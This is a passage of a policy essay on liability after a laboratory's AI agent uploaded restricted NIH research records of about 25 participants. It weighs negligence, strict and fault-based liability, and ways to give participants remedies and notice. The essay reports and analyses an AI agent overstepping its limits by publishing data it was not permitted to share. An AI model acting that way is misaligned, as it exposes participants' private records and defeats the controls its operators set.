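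The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules, but Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a bipartisan push in Congress for civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models. Stanciuc describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. That bill would be little help here, because the laboratory's agent did not hack anything. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan is more likely to apply, because it would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

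In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne warns that negligence law may be inadequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk from agents. Trahan's draft would address this problem. Strict liability would deal with it, but could lead AI companies to refuse research data altogether and give laboratories less reason to keep their projects' files apart. Dividing the loss according to fault seems better for this run, because both the laboratory and the developer could easily have prevented the upload.

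Even if companies and universities divide the loss, the participants might not receive anything. They consented through another institution, possibly years ago, and aren't parties to the NIH agreement. Bernier and colleagues describe the data holder as a proxy for participants, who have little bargaining power once they have consented. But NIH also wants researchers to use its data, and its main sanction is to suspend access, which doesn't compensate anyone.

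A participant who wanted to sue would first have to learn about the upload, then show that an unnamed record was hers and prove that publishing it had harmed her. Giving participants a right to enforce the contract directly could remove some of these obstacles. The European Union's standard clauses for sending personal data abroad let the people whose data is sent enforce many of the terms themselves. NIH could add a similar right to its agreement, with a fixed payment for each published record so that participants wouldn't have to prove a loss.

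The amount would need a cap. At $100 a record, the weekend upload would cost $2,500, but a file like the one from UK Biobank with diagnoses for more than 400,000 people would cost over $40 million. Many universities would stop holding such data if they faced that risk.

NIH could start by requiring the original study team to tell participants when somebody has published their records. Telling them would cost far less than compensating them, and most would otherwise never know they had a claim.
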